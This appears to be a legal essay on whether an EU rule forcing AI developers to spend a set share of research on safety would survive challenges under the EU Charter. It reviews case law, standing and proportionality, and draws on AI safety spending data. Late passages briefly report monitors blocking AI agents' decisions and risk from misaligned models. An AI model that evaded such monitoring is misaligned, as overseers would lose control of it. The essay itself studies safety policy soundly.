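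P would rather cite *Scarlet Extended*, a 2011 judgment on whether a Belgian court could order the internet provider Scarlet to filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music, permanently and at its own expense. The Court of Justice held that such an order would seriously infringe Scarlet's freedom to conduct a business, because the system would be complicated, costly and permanent. A safety share would also be costly, permanent and paid for by P. However, the filter served the interests of copyright holders and left Scarlet little choice of method. It also monitored every customer, so the Court relied on the customers' rights to data protection and information as well. The contrast with UPC suggests that an expensive duty is easier to defend if the company can choose how to fulfil it.

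### Limits that survived and limits that failed

*Sky Österreich* shows how much a company can lose without a breach of Article 16. Sky had bought the exclusive right to broadcast Europa League football in Austria, and spent several million euros a year on licences and production. The public broadcaster ORF paid it 700 euros a minute for extracts to use in news reports. An EU directive then capped the payment at the extra cost of giving ORF access to the satellite signal, which was zero.

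The Court upheld the cap. Sky could no longer choose its customer or its price, but it could still broadcast the matches and sell the rights. The directive also set "precise limits" on the loss: other broadcasters could use the extracts only in general news programmes, for no more than 90 seconds, and had to name the source. The Court weighed this loss against the public's right to information, which the Charter also protects.

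Almost six months later, in *Alemo-Herron v Parkwood Leisure* (2013), the Court ruled for the company. Employees of a London borough had contracts that tied their pay to collective agreements for local government. After privatisation they worked for Parkwood, a private company that could not take part in negotiating those agreements, and they claimed the pay rises in a later one. The Court held that member states could not make a new employer follow agreements concluded after the transfer if it could not take part in negotiating them. It reasoned that such a rule could reduce the employer's freedom of contract so far as to affect its very essence.

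In *AGET Iraklis*, the company wanted to close one of its three plants, and the Greek labour minister refused to authorise the redundancies, as Oxford Law Blogs' *Can Governments Control Mass Layoffs by Employers?* (2018) recounts. The Court called collective redundancies a "fundamental decision in the life of an undertaking", but it accepted that a government could have the power to oppose them. The Greek law failed because employers could not tell from its criteria when the minister would refuse. It required the minister to consider labour market conditions, the company's situation and the interests of the national economy.

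Predictability may explain these results. Sky could work out in advance what it would lose, whereas Parkwood depended on other people's negotiations and AGET Iraklis on a minister's view of the economy. The amount of money at stake does not explain the results, since the Court upheld the directive in *Sky Österreich* even though Sky lost the entire payment. The origin of the rules may also have mattered, since the rules that failed in the other two cases were national.

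A fixed 10% in an EU law resembles the cap on Sky's payments. P would know the percentage in advance and could budget for it. A share that changed automatically would be riskier. If the law followed ptd's forum post and required 25% once models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, P's obligation could change by more than a billion euros because the private organisation that calculates the index changed its method. P could then argue that its position resembles Parkwood's. Parliament and the Council could reduce this risk by writing the steps into the law and having a public body measure capability after hearing the providers.

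P can also argue from *AGET Iraklis* that, for a company that spends half its turnover on research, choosing what to study is at least as fundamental as deciding to close a plant. That would show that the limit is serious, but the Court accepted in the same case that governments may regulate such decisions if the criteria are clear.

### Whether P could tell which research counts

Under Article 52(1), a limit on a Charter right must be provided for by law. Article 55a would meet this requirement in form because it would be part of a regulation. In the *Amazon* case, the company did not contest this point.

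The law itself must also define the scope of the limits it places on Charter rights, but it may use open terms that can adapt to changing circumstances. The Court held this in *Poland v Parliament and Council*, a 2022 judgment on copyright filters. Open terms help a legislature regulating AI safety because a list of methods could be out of date within a year.

Open terms would still leave P with a practical problem. Suppose P spends 500 million euros a year on mixed work such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which can make models both safer and more useful, and has never counted this as safety research. If the work counts, P's safety share is 8%, and it has to redirect 200 million euros instead of 700 million. A law that required 10% for "safety research" and left the AI Office to decide at the end of the year what counted would closely resemble the Greek redundancy law. The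 Court assessed that law's vague criteria under proportionality, but P could raise the same complaint under either condition.

The trade association that supported Amazon also argued, unsuccessfully, that the duties were vague. The General Court replied that the association had not shown how this vagueness stopped the duties from protecting consumers. It also allowed the legislature to leave the details of data security to the researchers who request a platform's data. But a platform can usually correct a risk assessment if it misjudges what the assessment should contain, whereas a provider may discover only at the end of the year that it misjudged what counts towards its share and is 500 million euros short.

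Three additions to Article 55a would largely solve the problem. The law could define qualifying research by its purpose, with examples of what does and does not count, and leave a longer list to a delegated act. The AI Office could give binding answers about individual projects before the year begins. P should be able to defend its accounts before it is fined, as *UPC Telekabel* required for internet providers.

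### At what percentage a share would touch the essence

No limit on a Charter right may remove the essence of that right, whatever the limit's purpose. The Court has not set a percentage threshold for Article 16 and normally asks whether the company can still carry on its business as such. For example, Sky could still sell football coverage, and Amazon could still connect buyers and sellers. According to Scottish Legal News' *Legal criteria for opposing collective redundancies cannot be general and imprecise*, the Greek system also respected the essence in principle, because it did not rule out redundancies altogether.

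The test for P would be whether it could still develop and sell AI models. It now spends 9.7 billion euros a year on research other than safety and has a turnover of 20 billion euros.

| Required safety share | Other research if the budget stays at 10 billion euros | Total budget needed to keep other research at 9.7 billion euros | That budget as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 billion | 10.8 billion | 54% |
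| One-third | 6.7 billion | 14.6 billion | 73% |
| 50% | 5.0 billion | 19.4 billion | 97% |
| 83% | 1.7 billion | 58.2 billion | 291% |

A 10% share would leave P with 93% of its other research, which comes nowhere near impairing the essence of the freedom to conduct a business. The third that Bengio and colleagues called for would restrict P much more, but P would still have 6.7 billion euros a year to improve its products. At 50%, P would have to halve its other research or spend almost its entire turnover on research, and it could seriously argue that it was no longer free to develop competitive models. That argument would be strongest at 83%, the share of research implied by the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States.

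Even then, P might lose. It could keep selling its existing models, and its competitors in the EU would face the same restriction. The Court has upheld complete bans on products, including one on a type of oral tobacco in 2004. Much would depend on whether the judges saw P's business as selling AI services or as developing new models.

The same required share also affects companies differently. A company with P's turnover but a research budget of only 2 billion euros, 3% of it for safety, could meet a 50% share and keep all its other research by raising the budget to 3.9 billion euros, or 19% of turnover. No single percentage therefore reaches the essence of the freedom for every company. A legislature that wanted a high share could allow for this by capping the required amount as a percentage of turnover.

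In *Alemo-Herron*, the Court was concerned about a different danger, Parkwood's lack of influence, and mentioned no cost threshold. On that view, a 10% share could be harder to defend if the AI Office chose every project than a 30% share if P chose its own. *UPC Telekabel* supports the same conclusion, because UPC's free choice of method was the Court's first reason for finding the essence of the freedom untouched.

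### A recognised general interest

The aim of a safety share should be easy to defend. Under Article 52(1), a limit must genuinely meet an objective of general interest that the EU recognises, or protect the rights of others. The AI Act defines systemic risk partly by harm to health, safety, public security and fundamental rights, and the Court has long accepted preventing such harm as a legitimate aim. In *Amazon*, the General Court accepted consumer protection as an aim and repeated that this aim can justify "even substantial negative economic consequences" for some companies.

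Economic aims would be harder to defend. In *AGET Iraklis*, the Court accepted protecting workers and employment as legitimate aims, but held that a member state could not justify an obstacle to free movement by the interests of its national economy. That rule does not apply directly to an EU law tested against the Charter, and the Explanations recognise the EU's general objectives, which include economic growth. Even so, if the recitals mentioned building a European AI safety industry, P could argue that catastrophic risk was a pretext for industrial policy.

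P could also argue, based on the word "genuinely", that the law would hardly serve its stated aim if it defined safety research so loosely that P could comply by relabelling old projects. The proportionality test covers how much the share would have to reduce risk.

### Amazon's challenge to the duties of large platforms

The most recent major judgment on Article 16 concerns the Digital Services Act, which, like the AI Act, puts extra duties on a few large companies because of systemic risk. These duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. The Commission designated Amazon's online store in April 2023 because it exceeded that number. Amazon then had to assess and reduce the risks of its service, pay for an independent audit, offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling, publish a database of advertisements, give researchers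 access to data and pay a supervisory fee.

On 19 November 2025 the General Court rejected Amazon's challenge. It applied the *UPC Telekabel* test and agreed that the duties interfered with the freedom to conduct a business, because they could be costly, affect Amazon's organisation and require complex technical solutions. But it found the interference justified.

Amazon argued that online marketplaces cannot cause systemic risk because, unlike banks, they do not form a connected system in which one failure spreads to the others. The General Court replied that the law addresses risks to society as a whole, which a single marketplace can create if it reaches enough people. A similar argument would not help P much, because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk refers to a model's reach and to harm that can spread at scale, and does not require developers to depend on one another.

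Two other parts of the General Court's reasoning would help the EU defend a safety share. The court held that even if Amazon had so far checked its sellers well, its store could still expose many people to illegal products in future. By the same logic, P could not avoid a share just by pointing to its good safety record. The court also held that the legislature does not always need an impact assessment, and that one that underestimates the costs does not by itself make a law disproportionate. This weakens one of the oil and gas producers' complaints about the carbon storage duty.

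However, the duties in *Amazon* are quite different from a spending quota. They are tasks connected with a service that Amazon offers in the EU, and their cost depends on how efficiently Amazon does them. P could not reduce the cost of a 10% share by working more efficiently, because the duty is to spend that share. Amazon also gave the judges no estimate of the cost of changing its computer systems, whereas P could give them a figure of 700 million euros a year, calculated from the law.

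Commentators disagree about how far the judgment reaches. Their dispute is mainly about what "systemic" means. Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, argues that the EU supervises large platforms much as it supervises banks, by imposing preventive duties on the companies whose size makes them dangerous and reviewing the burden leniently. According to Stanescu, DSA Observatory's *What makes a risk "systemic"?* finds more of a break with financial law. If Stanescu is right, the AI Act's rules for the most capable models fit the same pattern well, and courts would probably review P with similar leniency.

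The judgment is not final. Amazon appealed, as Tar (2026) reported in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*. The Commission also appealed (C-47/26 P), although it had won. According to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026), the Commission disputes whether Amazon should have been allowed to challenge the duties in a case about its designation. Amazon's appeal could change what Article 16 means for P, and the Commission's could change when P can rely on it.

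### Is Article 16 a weak right?

Legal scholars have argued about how strong Article 16 is since the Court began to apply it. Peter Oliver asked in the title of a 2013 essay what purpose it serves, and Groussot, Pétursson and Pierce called their 2014 paper on it *Weak Right, Strong Court*. The argument that it is weak rests on its cautious wording and on *Sky Österreich*, where the Court allowed a "broad range of interventions". However, *The freedom to conduct a business and the right to receive information* (2014), a case note on that judgment, describes the Court's review as very thorough.

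Many who consider the right strong wish it were weaker. Most are labour lawyers reacting to the two cases that companies won. *The case of Alemo-Herron is a potential landmark* (2014), a labour law blog post, warned that the judgment gave "a new footing to judicial hostility" towards trade unions. Giubboni (2018), in *Freedom to conduct a business and EU labour law*, called *AGET Iraklis* "irretrievably bourgeois". O'Connor takes a middle position, finding that people have both exaggerated and underplayed the fears about Article 16 in employment law.

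Gill-Pedro, in *Freedom to Conduct Business in EU Law*, asks what kind of freedom Article 16 protects. If freedom means non-interference, every rule that restricts a company takes some of it away and needs a justification. If it means non-domination, a company is unfree only when someone has arbitrary power over it, so a general law that it can foresee and contest does not make it unfree. Gill-Pedro finds non-domination in the article's text and the older case law, but sees the Court moving towards non-interference.

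If Article 16 protects P against interference, any safety share needs a justification. If it protects P against domination, a clear 10% share adopted by Parliament and the Council would hardly engage the right, but a power for the AI Office to choose P's research projects plainly would. *UPC Telekabel* and *Amazon* support the wider definition, interference, because they treat a significant cost as enough. But the rules that failed in *Alemo-Herron* and *AGET Iraklis* gave someone else a power that the company could neither influence nor predict, so those results fit the domination definition quite well.

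The evidence favours the view that the freedom to conduct a business is a weak right against EU legislation. The EU courts do not appear to have struck down any EU legislation for breaching Article 16 alone, and companies' best-known victories were against national measures. P can make the EU justify a safety share, but it would probably win on Article 16 before the judges reach proportionality only if the law were badly drafted.

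### Property, scientific freedom and equal treatment

The right to property in Article 17 of the Charter would add little to P's case. It protects assets a company already has, and in *Sky Österreich* the Court excluded "mere commercial interests or opportunities". Article 17 therefore would not cover the profits P had hoped to make from the research it gave up. P's money is property, but P would spend it on its own research and keep the results. In *Amazon*, the General Court held that the duties imposed on Amazon did not deprive it of its platform and would be justified even if they affected its property.

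A duty to publish the research would raise more serious problems, because P could lose trade secrets. The General Court treated the forced disclosure of Amazon's confidential information as an interference with Article 7, which protects private life and extends to business activities. It accepted the interference because the published advertising data were limited and researchers who received other data had to keep them secure. Published findings could not be kept secure in this way, so the law would need exceptions for trade secrets and for results that could help attackers.

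Article 13 requires that scientific research be "free of constraint". How far this protects a company's product research is unsettled. A safety share would not ban any topic or dictate any result, although it would leave less money for other work. An objection based on Article 13 would be stronger if the AI Office had to approve P's methods or could refuse to count a study because it disliked the findings.

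Article 20 requires equal treatment, so the legislature needs an objective reason to treat comparable situations differently or different situations alike. Amazon complained that smaller marketplaces sell more illegal goods but are exempt from the extra duties. The General Court accepted the threshold of 45 million users because larger platforms expose more people to harm. It also accepted the Commission's argument that judging each platform individually would take longer, cost more and create legal uncertainty. The EU could defend the AI Act's computing threshold in the same way.

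P's better argument is that a flat percentage treats different companies alike. A provider with a dangerous model and one with a much safer model would both owe 10% of their research budgets. The EU could answer that larger research budgets tend to produce more capable models, and that nobody can yet measure a model's danger well enough to set a separate percentage for each provider. The second answer will become less convincing as the AI Office gets better at testing models.

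## How a challenge would reach the Court and how strictly it would review

Provider P could raise these arguments only in a case that a court agreed to hear. Any member state could challenge Article 55a as soon as Parliament and the Council adopted it, but P would normally have to wait until the Commission took a decision against it, or find a suitable case in a national court.

### Direct challenges to the law

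Under Article 263 TFEU, governments and companies have two months to ask the EU courts to annul an act. For a newly published law, the courts' rules add 14 days and another 10 for distance, so the deadline is closer to three months. A government does not have to show that the law affects it in any particular way.

Seven governments used this route against the Mobility Package, a group of EU laws on road transport from July 2020. They sued that October, and the Court of Justice ruled four years later. A challenge does not automatically suspend the law, so if a case about Article 55a took as long, P would have to redirect 2.8 billion euros (700 million a year for four years) before it knew the result. The Court can suspend a law while a case is pending, but it rarely treats a purely financial loss as serious enough to justify doing so.

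Companies have much less access. As PILA's *Advocate General Kokott clarifies standing in direct applications to the CJEU* (2013) explains, they can challenge

- an act addressed to them,
- another act that is of direct and individual concern to them, or
- a regulatory act that is of direct concern to them and does not entail implementing measures.

The Court explained individual concern in *Plaumann* (25/62), a 1963 case in which a German clementine importer challenged the Commission's refusal to let Germany lower its customs duty on the fruit. The Court held that an act concerns a company individually only if special characteristics or circumstances set it apart from everyone else, much as if the act were addressed to it. The importer's challenge failed because anyone could start importing clementines.

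P would have the same problem. Article 55a might cover only a dozen companies at first, but it would also cover any other company that later trained a large enough model. The third route, which the Treaty of Lisbon introduced in 2009, would not help either, because Article 55a would not be a regulatory act. In *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami and others v European Parliament* (2013), a case about an EU ban on trade in seal products, the Court held that a regulatory act is a general act that is not legislative, and Article 55a would be legislative. According to *Judicial Review of EU Acts after the Treaty of Lisbon*, a note on the first ruling in the seal case, the third route did not make legislation any easier for private parties to challenge.

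The drug companies that sued over the wastewater directive failed because they lacked individual concern, but Poland could challenge the same directive directly. P's quickest option would therefore be to persuade a government to sue before the deadline.

P would have a better claim to individual concern if Article 55a set minimum amounts only for companies that already had a model with systemic risk in 2025, because nobody could join that group later.

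### Waiting for a decision

Otherwise P would need a decision addressed to it, such as a fine for spending only 3% on safety. It could contest the fine in the General Court within two months and appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Under Article 277 TFEU, it could argue in the same case that Article 55a is invalid, even years after the deadline for challenging the law itself. If P won, the court would annul the fine. Article 55a would formally remain in force, but the Commission could hardly keep enforcing it against other providers.

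P might be able to get such a decision without breaking the law. If the AI Office gave binding answers on which projects count as safety research, P could contest a refusal to count 500 million euros of mixed work. P would have to show that its objections to the law were relevant to that refusal. The Commission's appeal in the *Amazon* case raises a similar issue.

A national court can also ask the Court of Justice whether an EU law is valid. The mobile operators in *Vodafone* and the campaigners in *Digital Rights Ireland* both reached the Court this way. In *Fédération bancaire française (FBF) v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (2021), the Court confirmed that EU law does not require challengers to show individual concern when they bring a case through a national court. A genuine dispute that raises the question is enough, even if no authority has yet applied the law to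 the company.

P would have difficulty finding such a dispute. The Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models itself, so there would usually be no national decision to contest. P might have a real disagreement with a customer about who pays for the extra research, but the Court refuses to answer questions from staged disputes. National judges can also reject the objections themselves, without referring them to the Court. Quelhas reports in *The Hazards of ESAs Guidelines Judicial Review* that the French banking federation, which had brought the *FBF* case, later brought another case in France against European Banking Authority guidelines, and that it did not lead to a referral.

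Gentile (2021) describes a rule from the *TWD* case that bars a party from pleading an act's invalidity in a national court if it could undoubtedly have challenged the act in the EU courts but did not. The rule rarely applies to general laws, but it clearly applies to a decision addressed to P.

| Form of the share | Member state | Provider P |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55a | Direct challenge | Plea of invalidity in a case about a decision, or a national court |
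| Delegated act, or implementing act for all providers | Direct challenge | Direct challenge if the act concerns P directly and entails no implementing measures |
| Decision or fine addressed to P | Direct challenge | Direct challenge, with a plea that the law is invalid |
| Code of Practice or guidance | Normally no direct challenge | Normally no direct challenge; possibly a national court |

### Why a voluntary code is hard to annul

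Even a government would struggle to get a safety share in the Code of Practice annulled. In *Belgium v Commission* (2018), Belgium challenged a Commission recommendation on protecting online gamblers, calling it a hidden directive and pointing out that national courts would have to take it into account. The Court of Justice declined to review it because Article 263 excludes recommendations, which give the institutions only a power "to exhort and to persuade". The Court allowed an exception for an act that is a recommendation in name only, which judges identify from the act's content, its context and the powers of the institution that adopted it.

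The guidelines in *FBF* came from the European Banking Authority and dealt with how banks design and sell products to consumers. National supervisors had to state whether they would comply and, if not, explain why. The French supervisor announced that it complied, and the federation asked France's highest administrative court to annul the announcement. The Court of Justice held that nobody could bring a direct action against the guidelines, since they bound neither supervisors nor banks, but that it could assess their validity for the French court. It then upheld them. Such challenges can succeed, however, and earlier in 2021, as Gentile recounts, the Court declared a non-binding recommendation from the same authority invalid because it contradicted an earlier judgment.

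Michal Bobek, the Court's adviser in *FBF*, proposed a broader test for direct challenges, based on whether people could reasonably see the act as inducing them to comply. Under that test, P would have a fair argument against a 10% target in the Code, because companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information. The Court still required the act to have binding effects, and the target would not bind anyone who had not agreed to it.

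The national route that worked for the French banks would probably help P little, because no national authority has to announce whether it follows the Code. Since independent experts write the Code, P might have to challenge the Commission's assessment that the Code is adequate, rather than the Code itself. P would have a much better case if the AI Office fined it under Article 55 simply for missing the 10%, because it could then argue that the Office had turned a voluntary figure into a binding one.

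### Two standards of review

Once a case is admissible, its outcome depends largely on how closely the judges examine the legislature's choices. In *Fedesa* (C-331/88), makers and sellers of veterinary medicines challenged an EU ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals, arguing that it had no scientific basis. The Court upheld the ban in 1990. Because agricultural policy involves political choices, the Court would annul a measure in that field only if it was manifestly inappropriate for its aim, so it did not ask whether the ban was the best solution.

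The Court was similarly lenient in *Vodafone*, which concerned an internal-market law. The mobile operators argued that a cap on wholesale prices alone would have been enough. The Court accepted caps on both wholesale and retail prices, partly because the Commission had studied the alternatives and the rules were temporary.

*Digital Rights Ireland* (C-293/12) shows the stricter approach. The Court held that the legislature may have less discretion when it interferes with fundamental rights, depending on the field, the right, the seriousness of the interference and its purpose. The data-storage directive affected practically everyone in the EU, so the Court allowed only what was strictly necessary. The directive failed this test, among other reasons because it covered people with no link to serious crime and did not adequately limit the authorities' access to the data.

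P would ask for strict review of Article 55a, arguing that a permanent duty worth 700 million euros a year seriously interferes with a Charter right and that control over what a company studies also affects scientific freedom. But all four factors favour lenient review. The field is technical and economic, Article 16 gives weak protection against EU legislation, P would keep most of its other research, and the aim is to prevent serious harm. If the law required nothing beyond the 10% share, the Court would very probably ask only whether the measure was manifestly inappropriate. Strict review would be more likely if the law also made P publish confidential findings, or if the AI Office could choose P's research projects.

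The Court would be less lenient about the limits of any power the law gave the Commission. In *FBF*, it called for "stringent" review of whether the banking authority had stayed within its precisely defined powers. By analogy, judges could defer to Parliament and the Council on the 10% figure and still examine closely whether a Commission act on qualifying research exceeded the powers delegated to the Commission.

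Under the lenient standard, P would have to show with specific evidence that the disadvantages of the share were disproportionate to its benefits. In the Mobility Package case, *Lithuania v Parliament and Council* (2024), three governments objected to the cost of a rule that hauliers must let drivers return home regularly. The Court rejected the objection because they gave no specific evidence, and Poland itself had called the costs "difficult to assess". P could give more specific evidence by producing its research accounts.

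### The cotton aid that left out labour

Even under the lenient standard, the legislature must be able to show the Court the basic facts behind its choice. The Council could not do this in *Kingdom of Spain v Council of the European Union* (2006). It had reformed the EU's aid for cotton so that farmers would receive 65% of the money whatever they grew, and the other 35% only if they grew cotton. The 35% was supposed to keep cotton profitable enough to stop other crops from replacing it.

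The Commission had calculated that a farmer would receive 1,789 euros per hectare of Spanish cotton, 750 from sales and 1,039 in aid. Costs of 1,045 euros would leave a margin of 744, compared with 334 for durum wheat and 914 for maize. Spain cited studies that included all labour and put the costs at 1,862 euros or more. With the Commission's income figure, those costs would mean a loss of at least 73 euros.

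The Commission had left out fixed labour costs, such as the work of farmers and their families, because it said the regional figures were unreliable and such work was hard to divide among a farm's crops. The Court did not decide whose total was right, but it found the relevance of the labour costs "scarcely deniable" and rejected technical problems as a reason to ignore them. Nobody had examined the effects on the ginning plants that process raw cotton either. Raw cotton is too expensive to transport far, so farmers cannot keep growing it without a plant nearby. The Court annulled the scheme but kept it in effect until the Council could replace it.

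The Council lost because it could not justify a percentage, and Parliament and the Council would also have to justify a percentage in Article 55a. They would face a similar accounting problem, because mixed research is difficult to divide between safety and capability. A farmer's time is also difficult to divide between cotton and wheat, and the Court did not accept that difficulty as an excuse.

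### The lorries that had to go home

Most of the Mobility Package survived in 2024. The Court annulled one rule, under which hauliers had to bring lorries used in international transport back to a base in their home country every eight weeks. The Commission had not proposed this rule, so its impact assessment did not cover it. Parliament and the Council argued that they had enough information from other sources, but the Court of Justice found each of them inadequate:

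- The impact assessment described the haulage market, but not what the return rule would do to it.
- It also examined other ways to make hauliers genuinely active in their home country, such as requiring a contract there, but none of these sent lorries home.
- It examined the return of drivers, who could travel by other means.
- An industry letter estimated that returns every three or four weeks would add 80 to 135 million kilometres a year, without explaining the calculation.
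- A study for a Polish industry group described its own estimates as preliminary and rough.

Parliament and the Council also referred to studies that governments had supplied, but the institutions had to show how they had used the data, not just that the studies existed. The Commission ordered a study of the return rule but published it in February 2021, seven months after the law was adopted.

The Court upheld another late addition, which made foreign hauliers wait four days after a period of domestic deliveries in a country before using the same lorry for more deliveries there. The Commission had considered and rejected this idea, but its impact assessment had examined a similar restriction, and its market forecasts were still relevant. The Court also upheld the rule on drivers' returns, although it differed from the proposal. The Commission had assessed a stricter version, so the final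 rule would affect hauliers less.

The Court never decided whether requiring the lorries to return was itself disproportionate, so Parliament and the Council could have adopted the rule again with better evidence, but would have needed a new proposal. In January 2025 the Commission said it had no plans for one, as Agence Europe's *European Commission will not reverse annulment of provision on return of vehicles* reported.

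### What an assessment of a safety share would need

The legislature does not always need a formal impact assessment and can take its facts from any source, including public ones. The AI Act's 2021 impact assessment would be of little help for Article 55a, because it was written before Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose models. It therefore did not examine the special duties of those models' providers or a research quota. In a case about a fine, P could also use this gap against the present Article 55 by pleading that the legislature lacked evidence for it. Parliament and the Council would then have to rely on other material from the negotiations.

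The cotton and lorry judgments suggest that an assessment of a safety share should contain:

1. The cost to different kinds of provider, measured in the unit that the law uses. This includes costs that are hard to calculate, such as those of separating mixed research.
2. The effects on businesses that depend on the providers. Companies that build products on P's models are in a similar position to the ginning plants if P takes computing power away from customers or delays new models.
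3. A reason for the percentage. The assessment could compare the costs and benefits of several floors, such as 5%, 10% and 15%.
4. The less burdensome alternatives, such as a reporting duty or a research plan for each model, and why they would achieve less. In the lorry case, the Court accepted such an explanation for not leaving drivers' returns to their own choice: employers could put pressure on them.
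5. Evidence of how far more safety research would reduce systemic risk.
6. The method and assumptions behind each estimate, so that judges can follow the calculation.

All of this has to be available before Parliament and the Council adopt the law, and it has to fit the version they adopt. Suppose the Commission assesses a 10% floor on all research spending, and Parliament and the Council settle on 8%. P would have to redirect 500 million euros instead of 700 million, and the assessment would probably still be good enough, as it was for the milder rule on drivers. But suppose the Commission assesses a 10% floor on staff spending, which costs P nothing, and the negotiators extend it to all research spending. P would then have to redirect 700 million euros under a rule whose cost nobody had examined, and Article 55a would have the same weakness as the rule on lorries.

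A share added during negotiations on another law would be especially vulnerable to challenge. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe (sorry, Magritte)*, a comment on the Commission's plans for fast "omnibus" amendments, the lobbyist Lowet (2025) warns that laws proposed without an impact assessment are harder for Parliament and the Council to defend in court. If a member of Parliament proposed Article 55a as an amendment to the next omnibus, the negotiators would have to assemble the evidence themselves.

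## Applying the proportionality test to a 10% share

With that evidence, the Court of Justice would decide whether a 10% floor on all research spending is suitable for reducing systemic risk, whether a milder measure would work equally well, and whether the burden is out of proportion to the benefit. The floor would make Provider P redirect 700 million euros a year. Under the lenient standard that probably applies, P would have to show that the floor clearly fails one of these tests.

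### What developers spend on safety now

A floor increases safety research only if developers are below it. The best published figure is from Anthropic, which used 6% of its research compute for safety research from 13 to 20 July 2026. Among research that AI carries out, the share was about 12%, according to 凤凰网. Anthropic considers these figures conservative because they exclude work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute for classifiers that screen for misuse, but nobody outside the company has checked them.

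Staff counts are rougher. A Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), estimated how many people at the leading developers work on safety. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports the estimate as roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of the safety staff worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The count has no fixed definition of safety work, and the 11,000 include people who do no research, so the safety share of research staff must be higher.

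A January 2026 forum post, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, examined publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that the share on safety was falling at Anthropic, but it calls the connection between publications and actual effort dubious. Asking the companies directly has not worked well either. Five developers answered a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that asked how many technical staff their safety teams had. Only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+".

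None of these sources measures safety research in money. The research group Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three AI companies into research compute, other compute and staff, but it could not separate out staff costs for Anthropic, let alone safety spending. Leading developers are probably below 10%, but the evidence does not show how far below, and the cost of the law depends on that gap. If P spent 6% of its computing budget on safety instead of 2%, its overall share would be 6.6% and it would have to redirect 340 million euros, less than half of what it would have to redirect at 2%.

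### Does more safety research reduce risk?

The Court can accept an imperfect remedy. In *Schwarz* (2013), a case about fingerprints in passports, it accepted that the checks would sometimes let the wrong person through because they made this significantly less likely. Similarly, a safety share would have to make serious harm less likely, but would not have to rule it out.

There is good evidence that the problem is still unsolved. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced models and introduced new safety monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). In the same month, Anthropic's monitoring system blocked over 20,000 agent decisions, about 0.002% of more than a billion. Some of those were presumably harmless. A news report on the trading site Webull says that Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned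 models in high-stakes settings. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

In the AI Safety Index, seven experts graded nine companies on several measures, including how they prepare for a catastrophic loss of control, for which the highest grade was a D+. Some of the experts also doubted popular lines of safety research, such as interpretability, because "detection is not prevention".

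P could use the same evidence to argue that more safety research will not help much if companies hold back from using the precautions they already have. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, in some cases because competitors might not pause.

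This is a serious objection to a share on its own, but Article 55a would supplement Article 55, which holds evaluations to a state-of-the-art standard. A better method for detecting deception would raise the standard every provider has to meet, as long as others learn of it. The share would pay for new methods, and the existing duty would put pressure on companies to use them.

No study has measured how much risk a given amount of safety research removes. Gan simulates a developer moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on. In the simulation, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting risk. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months in which AI reaches the level of top experts. But the model assumes that safety compute produces knowledge that lowers later risk, which P would dispute,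 so it cannot prove that a safety share works.

The better evidence is that earlier safety research has produced things developers now use, including classifiers and some of the monitoring described above. It would not be manifestly inappropriate for Parliament and the Council to expect more of the same. I would therefore expect

 the Court to find a safety share suitable in principle, provided that the money reaches useful research.

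### Whether the money would reach useful research

P appears to have good projects on which to spend another 700 million euros a year, though it might argue otherwise. By its own figures, 240 of its 2,000 researchers work on safety, with far less computing than their colleagues. The table is based on the assumption that P keeps the same staff and spends all the redirected money on computing.

| | Now (3%) | 10% share | One-third |
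|---|---|---|---|
| Safety spending (million euros) | 300 | 1,000 | 3,333 |
| Computing per safety researcher (million euros) | 0.75 | 3.7 | 13.4 |
| Computing per other researcher (million euros) | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.3 |

At 10%, P's safety researchers would still have less compute than their colleagues, so P could comply without hiring anyone. P could object that safety research needs less compute, as Anthropic has said. But OpenAI's former safety team repeatedly asked for chips and did not get them, which suggests that some safety researchers could use more.

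If a third of computing went to safety, each safety researcher would have four times as much as a colleague outside safety. P could avoid this by also raising safety to a third of its staff, but it would then need about 427 more safety researchers, more than the 373 people in Olson's count for four leading companies together. Outside researchers could fill part of the gap. A $2 million OpenAI grant programme on AI and mental health drew more than 1,000 applications, although that number is weak evidence of how many people could do good work on controlling advanced models.

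Relabelling capability work as safety research is a bigger danger than a lack of safety projects. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a strict rule under which any work that makes models more capable counts as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. This would stop P from counting its 500 million euros of mixed work. It would also address the concern that a safety share might speed up the development of dangerous models. However, P would get no credit for some valuable safety work.

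The two also suggest that companies publish descriptions of, say, 30 projects outside capability research, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they use. Suppose a tenth of the compute that P reports as safety research belongs to relabelled projects. The chance that all 30 draws miss them is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If the share is only 2%, the chance is 55%. Random checks would therefore expose large-scale relabelling, if the auditor can recognise it from the description.

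Measuring the exact share is harder. Dean and Larsen estimate that thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies try to cheat. That is accurate enough to verify the large cut in capability research they consider, in their example from 66% of compute to 20%. But if the 6% means percentage points of compute, a provider that reports a 10% safety share could have a true share of 4%. A fine for a 9.5% share would be hard to defend with measurements this imprecise.

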